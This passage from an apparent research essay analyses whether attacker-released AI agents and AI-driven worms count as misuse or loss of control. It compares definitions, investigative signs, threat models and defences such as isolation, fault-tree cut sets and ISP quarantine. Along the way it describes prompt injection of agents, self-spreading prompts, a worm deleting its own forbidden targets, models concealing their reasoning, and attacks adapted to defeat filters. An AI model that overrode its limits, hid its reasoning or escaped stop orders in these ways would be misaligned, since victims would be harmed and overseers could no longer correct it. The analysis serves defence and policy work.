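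Control also comes in levels, according to Chin and colleagues. If the Alder agent sends the wrong year's invoices first, the attacker has lost control of a detail but may still get everything they wanted. If the agent obeys every instruction but sets off an alarm that leads the police to the attacker, the attacker has lost what mattered most despite controlling the details.

### Does it stay misuse because a person released it?

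Some people treat misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who lists a "bad guy" getting superintelligence before anyone else and "loss of control incidents" as separate categories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly separates people who repurpose AI for harm from AI systems that slip out of control. Neither was discussing an attacker who loses control of their own agent, so they might not call that case misuse alone.

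Stix and colleagues come closer to that view. They expect either misalignment or a malfunction unrelated to it to trigger loss of control, and don't list deliberate attacks as a trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, also treat the two dangers as separate, and argue that reducing one can increase the other. Many current techniques for making AI follow people's goals plausibly also make it more useful to someone with harmful goals. An attacker would benefit from the same techniques, because an agent that reliably follows its user is less likely to escape its attacker's control.

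The best argument for calling such cases misuse is practical, since a model provider could have kept the agent from running on its model by refusing to serve the attacker, whatever the agent might have done later. Calling them misuse also keeps responsibility with the person who launched the agent. The court in the Morris case similarly required proof that Morris intended the access, but not that he intended the damage.

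An attacker's decision to release an AI agent isn't enough to make everything it does misuse, because people choose to release almost every AI system. If that choice were enough, a company could never lose control of a product it had launched on purpose. The attacker, unlike the company, had a harmful purpose, which is a reason to count the harm they wanted as misuse. That reason applies less well if a worm deletes a hospital from its list of forbidden targets and attacks it. The attacker may still deserve the blame, but they wrote the list to prevent such an attack.

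The police also can't tell from the label whether an arrest would help. They would need to know whether the agent still depends on the attacker.

### Is it loss of control once nobody can stop it?

Another view is that loss of control begins when nobody can stop the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to this view. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's definition and builds on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" to reserve emergency measures for catastrophes. Neither document claims that a case stops being misuse at that point.

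The definition has two conditions because an attacker can lose control of an agent that defenders could still easily stop. In one version of the Alder example, a mail filter cuts the attacker off from the hijacked agent before anyone at Alder has noticed the hijacking. Chin and colleagues think control requires both sensing what is happening and having the power to intervene. By that standard, neither Alder nor the attacker controls the agent. But Alder could regain control in a minute by clearing the agent's memory, so the case fails the condition about cost. That seems right, since few people would want an emergency response to a problem with one mailbox.

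WannaCry, though not an AI system, shows how much the wording of that condition matters. The 2025 edition of the safety report required "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that phrase. Before Marcus Hutchins registered the web address in the worm's code, defenders had no clear path to stopping the outbreak, even though registering the address was cheap. An AI system in that position would have been out of control under the older wording until somebody read the code, but not under the 2026 wording, because regaining control was never extremely costly. An investigator working during the outbreak could have applied only the older test.

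The view is also hard to apply to large numbers of copies. Suppose a worm that carries its own model has infected two million television boxes. Any owner can stop the copy on their own box by unplugging it, but nobody can unplug all of them. If each box took 20 minutes to clean, cleaning them all would take about 670,000 hours, or more than 300 people working full time for a year. It would take even longer if uncleaned boxes kept reinfecting the others. People could disagree about whether that is "extremely costly", so one could reasonably say the outbreak is uncontrollable even though each copy can be controlled.

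The strangest case is an agent that only its attacker can stop. Because "anyone" includes the attacker, the agent is under control while the attacker is free. If the police arrest the attacker and nobody else can use the stop command, the agent is out of control from that moment, although it behaves exactly as before and the victims notice no difference. An arrest could therefore cause a loss of control. This is a fair description of what has changed, since before the arrest the police could have forced or paid the attacker to stop the agent, though it sounds absurd as a judgment about blame.

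### Can it be both?

A case can be both misuse and loss of control if "misuse" describes how it began and "loss of control" describes the state it has reached. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports this reading, since its loss-of-control scenarios range from accidental to intentional and include deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems. Barrett and colleagues list intention as one way accounts of loss of control vary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, names an individual who "deliberately unleashes a powerful system" as one possible cause of loss of control.

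An attacker may deliberately build an agent with no means of stopping it. If nobody else can stop the agent either, society has lost control of it, even though everything has gone as the attacker planned. Such a case begins as misuse and results in loss of control.

One objection is that "loss of control" becomes too broad a term. Every hijacking takes control away from an operator, so every hijacking would be a loss of control for somebody. Some fields already use the term this way. Stix and colleagues found US defence documents that apply it to an adversary taking over a weapon. The researchers worry, however, that a loose definition will lead to "crying wolf" over minor AI incidents, and they propose measuring severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

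They derive three degrees of loss of control from these. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and it causes less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The Alder agent would be a deviation at most. A worm on two million devices might be bounded if it did enough damage, but one that only wasted electricity would be very persistent without being severe.

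A harder objection is that "how it began" covers two different things. The attacker caused the release, but something else may have caused the loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses four questions from safety engineering that help to separate them. They are about how control of a system can fail, and they apply to an attacker as well as to a developer:

- The attacker has accurate information and gives a bad order. Morris set his one-in-seven rule himself, before release, and the worm followed it.
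- The attacker gives a bad order because the information is wrong, as when an agent misreports which company it has broken into.
- The attacker gives a good order that never arrives, as when Alder's mail filter blocks the message telling the agent to stop.
- The order arrives and the agent does something else. A worm that deletes an address from its list of forbidden targets is a case of this, if one counts the list as an order.

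Only the last of these resembles misalignment, and even then the model may never have learned that the list was an order. In the others, a perfectly obedient agent could still escape its attacker's control. When a person released the agent and nobody can now stop it, the most defensible answer is that it is both misuse and loss of control, because considering the release, the failure and the present state separately gives a fuller account than either label alone. That answer is informative only if it includes who has lost control.

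### The definitions applied to four cases

The verdicts depend on details, so each case needs some assumptions:

- **Obedient hijacked agent:** The Alder agent forwards invoices as instructed. The attacker can stop it, and so could Alder.
- **Prompt that its author can't recall:** A self-copying prompt has reached thousands of agents. Their owners can each clean up in minutes, and they are removing it faster than it spreads.
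- **Worm that edits its limits:** The worm attacks a hospital after deleting it from the forbidden list. Its model runs on the attacker's own server, so the attacker can still switch it off.
- **Agent with its attacker in prison:** The agent runs on hijacked devices and does exactly what its attacker designed it to do. The attacker destroyed the only key to its stop command before the arrest, and defenders can't remove copies as fast as they appear.

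Real attackers have come closest to the obedient agent. The other three extend what researchers have seen in experiments.

| Definition | Obedient hijacked agent | Prompt its author can't recall | Worm that edits its limits | Attacker in prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Probably not | Probably not | Only if losing the ability to direct it is enough | Yes |
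| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No | No | No, but a warning sign | Unclear |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misuse | Misuse, perhaps also structural | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse |

The safety report and the Senate bill give opposite answers in all four cases. The safety report defines loss of control by whether anyone can stop the system, so only the last case qualifies, the agent whose attacker is in prison. The bill defines it by whether the system departs from what its designers or operators wanted. The other three cases qualify under the bill because the hijacked agents depart from their operators' wishes and the worm departs from its designer's. The last agent is the most dangerous of the four, but it doesn't qualify because it is doing what its designer wanted.

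That last "no" assumes the attacker counts as the designer. If the designer is the company that trained the model, the agent is probably breaking the company's rules, so the answer becomes yes. The senators presumably didn't have criminals in mind when they wrote "designers or operators", and the wording fits legitimate systems much better.

For a similar reason, it is unclear whether Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would count the prison case as loss of control. Their definition requires the agent to stray from authorised constraints, and this agent has stayed within the only constraints its attacker gave it. Yet if it did harm at scale, the case would match much of their description of Level 5, in which corrective measures no longer work.

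Small changes to the facts would alter other verdicts, even if the agent itself became no more capable or rebellious. If the worm that edits its limits ran its model on captured machines, the attacker might have no way to switch it off, and whether this counted as loss of control under the safety report would depend on whether defenders could. If owners of the infected agents stopped cleaning up, the prompt might become extremely costly to remove.

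### Signs that an investigator could check

Most of the seven warning signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose would not show that an attacker had lost control. A malicious agent may deceive people, resist removal and take resources without permission because its attacker told it to. Unusual network connections or requests for extra permissions can reveal that an agent is acting against its operator, but an investigator cannot show that it is acting against its attacker without evidence of what the attacker wanted.

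The clearest sign of loss of control would be a record showing that the agent received an order and then disobeyed it. In the attack on the European telecommunications company, for example, anyone with the full session transcripts could check whether the agent touched the three forbidden machines or kept working after it received a stop order. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly asks what the prompts said in the summer's tests, which would help to separate the models' behaviour from badly specified limits. Investigators of criminal attacks will seldom have both the prompts and the transcripts.

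The agent's written reasoning could help show whether it misunderstood an order or ignored it. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models did not always disclose their real reasoning, so a transcript in which an agent sounds confused is weaker evidence than a record of what it did.

Investigators could look for loss of control by comparing copies of an agent, even if they never find its attacker. Samples from different machines might have different target lists, or some might have lost the payload. The attacker may have sent an update that caused these differences, so investigators would also need network records or file histories showing that the copies made the changes themselves. Even then, the attacker may have wanted the agent to adapt, so a shortened list of forbidden targets would be better evidence of lost control than a new way of breaking in.

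Activity that continues after an attacker's arrest is easy to observe but ambiguous. The agent may no longer need the attacker, or an accomplice may have taken over. Seizing the server that sends the agent's orders is a more direct test. If copies keep choosing new targets without incoming commands, they are running by themselves, though they may still be doing what the attacker planned for that situation.

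An attacker might also try to warn the victims, as Morris did through his friend at Harvard. A warning sent during the outbreak, with a fix that works, is fairly good evidence that the attacker wanted it to stop. A suspect who claims after an arrest that the damage was a mistake gives much weaker evidence, because the suspect may say so to look less guilty.

Investigators could find out whether anyone can still stop the agent by counting new infections as defenders remove old ones, checking whether cleaned machines become infected again, and estimating what removing the rest would cost. None of this requires knowing the attacker's name, instructions or motives, so investigators could establish that an agent was out of everyone's control without knowing whether it had ever disobeyed the person who released it.

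## Which threat models and defences does this change?

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, how, and how bad it could be. If attackers can lose control of their agents, an assumption in the usual models of misuse, misalignment and extortion is wrong. Practical defences change less, because an agent needs access, permissions and computing power regardless of who directs it.

### Three assumptions that fail

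People who study misuse often assume that the attacker's aims and skill limit the harm. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, look at worms that encrypt or destroy data. For each class of attacker, they estimate the danger as

expected damage = capability × willingness × damages

Capability is the chance that attackers in that class could build such a worm, willingness is the chance that at least one of them would release it if they could, and damages is the cost of the attack. If capability is 40%, willingness is 50% and an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $2 billion.

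Their model allows for harm the attacker didn't want. They think a substantial part of NotPetya's cost may have been accidental, and that worst-case versions of NotPetya and WannaCry could have cost around $100 billion.

The limit on skill is harder to defend. Capability in the formula means what the attacker can build before release, but the Toronto worm also used security advisories published after its model's training ended. An attacker who had never heard of those flaws would still have gained the machines. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to a major worm is the need for an "elite exploit", a break-in method that needs no action by the user, gives extensive control of the machine and works on widely used software. The Toronto worm spread without one by trying many known flaws and weak passwords, but it was far slower than WannaCry, so Halstead and Righetti may still be right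 about sudden worldwide outbreaks.

In a typical threat model of misalignment, the dangerous goal arises during the developer's own training, and the system has to escape the developer's safeguards before it can do much harm outside. Developers therefore test models before release, watch how they behave internally and guard the weights. But an attacker can write the goal into a prompt and run the agent on a downloaded model, so the agent can act in the outside world without first escaping the developer's safeguards.

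Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed their warning signs to help policymakers, researchers and AI companies monitor the risk. But when an agent is malicious, the attacker running it is best placed to see the early signs and is unlikely to report them.

Extortion depends on the attacker being able to call the attack off. A victim who cares only about money should pay at most the cost of the harm multiplied by how much paying reduces its probability. Suppose an attacker has 100 copies of an agent on a company's network, and any one of them could do the full $10 million of damage. The attacker sends a stop order after payment, as promised, but each copy has a 95% chance of receiving it. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 100 copies stop is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so paying is worth about $60,000 to the company.

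An attacker who can't reliably order the agent to stop could still collect ransoms from victims who don't know this, at least until the problem becomes widely known.

Governments have a similar problem if they threaten to retaliate unless an attack stops, because a state that has lost control of its worm can't comply. Threats made before the release can still work, since the attacker can comply by not releasing the worm. But retaliation afterwards may punish a state for hitting a target it never chose.

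### What the agent still needs

Matsuoka lists five conditions for an agent to steal data: access to a secret, something that triggers the theft, a harness that lets the agent act, a way to send the data out, and someone able to receive it. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. If the attacker is in prison and has no accomplices, the last condition fails, though the data may still end up with strangers. An agent that deletes files doesn't need a recipient, so losing the attacker matters less for sabotage than for theft.

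Permissions protect less than they seem to, because a hijacked agent can do harm with the permissions it already has. Zha and Wang tested worms that relied on ordinary actions such as reading files, saving notes and posting messages, and found that existing access controls, which set in advance what each agent may do, were not enough to stop them.

The paper proposing the RTW-A defence argues that the danger arises when an agent saves text from an untrusted source, later reads it back as if it were its own, and then does something risky. RTW-A breaks this sequence by preventing the agent from rereading such text where it could affect later decisions. It also seals configuration files and limits risky actions once the agent has had to read outside material. RTW-A reportedly blocked every attack demonstrated in the paper and still let the agents do ordinary work. The paper also offers a mathematical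 proof, but the proof assumes that the software tracks everything that came from an attacker, including summaries and paraphrases.

Denying computing power to an agent is harder. Attempts to run models on hijacked servers and television boxes suggest that cutting off one source may only slow the agent down.

### Would attackers avoid tools they can't control?

Organised criminals have good reasons to avoid AI agents whose implanted goals they may lose control of. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million computers, more than the Ukrainian group behind it had intended. Halstead and Righetti report that the worm attracted so much attention from security researchers that the group considered it "too hot to use" for a major attack.

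Criminals also depend on governments that tolerate them. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested the DarkSide group after the group's attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, avoids certain sectors for this reason. The Colonial Pipeline attack didn't involve a worm, but a worm could easily cause the same kind of trouble by reaching a hospital or a pipeline.

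Worms also haven't been very profitable. Negotiating ransoms with thousands of small victims takes more work than concentrating on a few rich ones. North Korea's WannaCry worm collected only about $250,000 in ransoms, compared with $81 million from the country's targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from one on a cryptocurrency exchange. Mistakes in WannaCry's code and payment system reduced its takings, so the comparison somewhat understates what a worm can earn.

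States have to worry about hitting themselves or their allies. Russia seems not to have used another worm after NotPetya, even in its later war with Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think the damage to other countries may have deterred Russia, but they also say it may have lacked the means or preferred to save its best exploits for spying.

One reason not to expect restraint is that some attackers have less to lose. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers. Some wanted to show off, and others apparently wanted to cause as much damage as possible. One person wrote ILOVEYOU, which corrupted documents on about 50 million machines, in an estimated two weeks. These attacks became rarer after Microsoft and others improved email filtering and software updates, so the decline probably happened more because hackers became less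 able to launch them than because they became less willing.

Other attackers may be careless, or may decide that harming a rival is worth the risk. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, has suggested that flaws in its code show it got out before its developers had finished it. The attackers behind NotPetya released their worm during an armed conflict, when a state may accept collateral damage that it would avoid in peacetime. North Korea has less to fear from its own worm because it has so little equipment connected to the internet, although the worm could still harm its ally China, which has much more.

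Halstead and Righetti estimated, for each class of attacker, how likely it was that at least one would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to. They compared their estimates with those of four cybersecurity experts and 13 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist working alone | 99% | 90% | 99% |
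| Professional working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The experts disagree greatly about teams, and four experts are too few to settle the question. Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in their own figures for the three kinds of team. Respondents also differed widely about lone hackers, but their median estimates of the chance that at least one would do it were 85% or more.

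The estimates are about the least restrained person in each class, so they don't imply that most hackers are reckless. Halstead and Righetti put the number of hobbyists at about a million. If each decides independently and about five in a million are willing, the chance of at least one release is about 99%. An outbreak could therefore happen even if almost all of them hold back.

These estimates are for worms that people might write with an AI system's help, not for worms that carry a language model. Attackers might be more wary of an agent because it can change its own plans, or less wary because they can give it limits in plain language and may expect it to obey them. The little evidence from real agents is mixed. The operator who attacked the European telecommunications company put three machines off limits, but the attackers behind the agent that Symantec captured let it take 100,000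 actions without approval.

Restraint among gangs and governments therefore does protect against these attacks, but only while less restrained people are unable to carry them out. Better AI tools could give those people the ability.

### Does the model's own conduct limit the agent?

A model may refuse to attack anyone, or may stop when it detects that it is harming bystanders, as Anthropic's research model did in one test. The agent would then be less useful to the attacker, but also less likely to escape the attacker's control.

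How much protection this gives depends heavily on the model. Matsuoka cites a 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which planted malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant tests and to download or run malware in 49%. The versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 tested averaged 4% on each, and OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, had rates of 27% and 28%. These figures include attempts that the agent's tools blocked. The evaluators also didn't adapt their instructions to each model, as a determined attacker would.

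An attacker who launches their own agent can choose a compliant model, while one who hijacks someone else's agent has to work with the model it already uses. The Toronto researchers didn't need to alter their model, and its ordinary training evidently didn't stop it from breaking into machines or deleting addresses from the forbidden list. Running everything in a test network may have made the model more likely to comply, but the researchers don't report whether it detected this.

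With an open-weight model, an attacker can also train the refusals away. It is less clear how this affects the rest of the model's good conduct. OpenAI's version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse was not broadly misaligned, so a model without refusals can still behave reasonably in other ways. However, training on harmful examples can make a model behave badly on much more than the task in the examples. An attacker who uses such examples to make an agent compliant might also remove whatever would have made it spare a hospital or obey an order to stop. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, for instance by giving the same limits to an original model and an altered one and counting how often each breaks them.

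Safeguards on commercial models may still be worthwhile. The median expert and forecaster in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected them to reduce the danger from worms, compared with openly releasing an equally capable model without safeguards. Respondents thought skilled attackers could probably get round the safeguards, so the main effect would be on less skilled attackers, who, by the median answers, would also show the least restraint. The median answers also favoured giving trusted defenders a model four months before its open release, but some respondents argued that the open release would cancel much of the benefit.

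### Controls that close all three routes

For defenders who run agents themselves, Matsuoka works out which combinations of controls would prevent a large attack. In his scenario, many agents acquire the same hidden rule, and a later trigger makes them delete everything they can reach. Six things must all happen, whichever way the rule spreads:

- **I:** someone implants the rule.
- **D:** the rule survives, dormant, until the attack.
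- **T:** something triggers it.
- **A:** the harness lets the agent act on it.
- **W:** important files or systems are within the agent's reach.
- **U:** detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage small.

The attack also has to reach many agents. An attacker could plant the rule before release, in a model or add-on that many people install (R_I), or seed it afterwards in places such as shared memory (R_S). In both cases, the attacker also has to get the trigger to many agents (R_T). Alternatively, infected agents could pass the attack to one another (R_P). If ∧ means "and", and C stands for I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U, the three routes are

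planted before release = C ∧ R_I ∧ R_T

seeded afterwards = C ∧ R_S ∧ R_T

passed between agents = C ∧ R_P

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal closes every route. It is minimal if leaving out any member would reopen a route. Every route needs all six conditions in C, so each of the six is a minimal cut set by itself. Defenders who leave those six in place must remove R_P to close the last route. To close the other two, they must remove either R_T, which both routes need, or both R_I and R_S. This gives two more minimal cut sets, {R_T, R_P} and {R_I, R_S, R_P}.

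The table shows what some common controls would achieve if they worked perfectly.

| Control | Planted before release | Seeded afterwards | Passed between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan models and add-ons before use | Closed | Open | Open |
| Filter triggers out of incoming messages | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Filter triggers and isolate agents from each other | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Scan releases, control what agents save, and isolate agents | Closed | Closed | Closed |
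| Block destructive actions outside the model | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Keep backups that agents can't touch | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Scanning a model can't find a rule that an attacker later puts in its memory. Filtering incoming messages doesn't stop agents from passing a rule to each other through channels the filter doesn't cover.

Neither control works perfectly. A Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it was tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Filters do worse against attackers who study them. Researchers who adapted their attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although many of the original tests had reported almost no successful attacks.

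Matsuoka therefore prefers to remove A, W or U. Ordinary software can block a command to delete a thousand files even if nobody knows whether the model contains a hidden rule. For example, an organisation could route every tool request through a separate program with a fixed list of permitted actions, let agents read important files but not change them, and protect backups with passwords that no agent has.

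These controls can make agents less useful. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from directing an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while maintaining its security guarantee. An organisation whose agents fail at a third of their work may be tempted to add exceptions, and one badly chosen exception could reopen all three routes.

The main advantage of these controls is that they don't depend on what the attacker wants. A separate program that blocks mass deletion works equally well whether the attacker is directing the agent, has lost contact with it, or never knew that someone else had found the trigger.

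These defences don't cover everything. An attacker who launches their own agent won't send its commands through the victim's list of permitted actions. The victim can still protect the targets and the backups, but has to rely on conventional security to keep the agent out. Backups limit only the damage from deletion and can't make stolen data secret again. Matsuoka also acknowledges that recovery doesn't undo the first local loss.

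### Stopping an agent after release

Once an attack is under way, Matsuoka would limit what the agents can do before looking for the attack's cause. Defenders would cancel the agents' passwords, block outgoing connections, turn off automatic forwarding, make shared storage read-only and isolate affected machines. They could do this without knowing the trigger or where the hidden rule is. They would then rebuild the agents' memory, add-ons and settings from clean sources, and restore network access in stages. If they restored everything at once, an old backup or an infected agent elsewhere could bring the rule back.

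Cutting off access to the model stops only agents that depend on a commercial provider. Shutting down the attacker's server can make things worse if the server was the only way to send the agents a stop order, as it was with one version of AgentWorm. Investigators who seize such a server should find out whether it can stop the agents before they switch it off.

Internet providers can isolate infected customers, and there is some encouraging evidence from Mirai, malware that took over poorly secured household devices. The Russian technology site iXBT covered Anthropic's study of such devices in *Anthropic предупреждает*. It misread the original study when it claimed that internet providers cleared 92% of the Mirai botnet in 14 days by isolating infected networks.

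The figure comes from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), which followed 220 infected customers of one medium-sized European internet provider in 2017 and 2018. The provider quarantined some of them, restricting their connection to 41 approved websites and showing them a page about the infection and how to remove it. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined group's infections were gone. Customers who only received an email did no better than those who heard nothing.

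But between 58% and 74% of infections cleared up without help in the control group and in two comparison networks where nobody notified the customers, probably because Mirai didn't install itself permanently. Quarantine therefore accounted for only 18 to 34 percentage points of the 92%. An AI-driven worm might not go away so easily, since some copies of the Toronto worm set themselves up to restart after a shutdown.

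The 92% also leaves out infections that the provider never knew about. The provider relied on daily reports from a security organisation, which listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues could see with their own monitoring. If the provider had quarantined everyone in a day's report and 92% had removed the infection, this would have removed only about 9% of the infections visible that day.

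While a worm is still spreading, finding infections matters more than cleaning them quickly, because a strict quarantine stops a device from infecting others even before its owner fixes it. If each copy would otherwise make R new ones, and providers isolate a share f of copies before they spread, the reproduction number falls to R × (1 − f). If R is 2, isolating a tenth of the copies lowers the reproduction number only to 1.8, and providers would need to isolate more than half to make the outbreak shrink.

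The study also had two more hopeful results. Only 5% of the customers who had removed Mirai were reinfected in the next five months, even though vulnerable devices in the researchers' lab were reinfected within minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference. Many customers also got rid of the infection despite misunderstanding it. Some, for example, ran antivirus software on a computer when the infected device was something else.

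More than 87% of the infected addresses the researchers saw worldwide were on home broadband networks, so internet providers are well placed to act. Çetin and colleagues nevertheless doubted that quarantine would become widespread, because providers have little incentive to pay for it. A provider has to deal with the customers it cuts off, while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks. Governments can reduce the number of easy targets, as Britain has done by banning default passwords on such devices. That would help against worms that guess passwords, but *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to be able to adapt to such defences.
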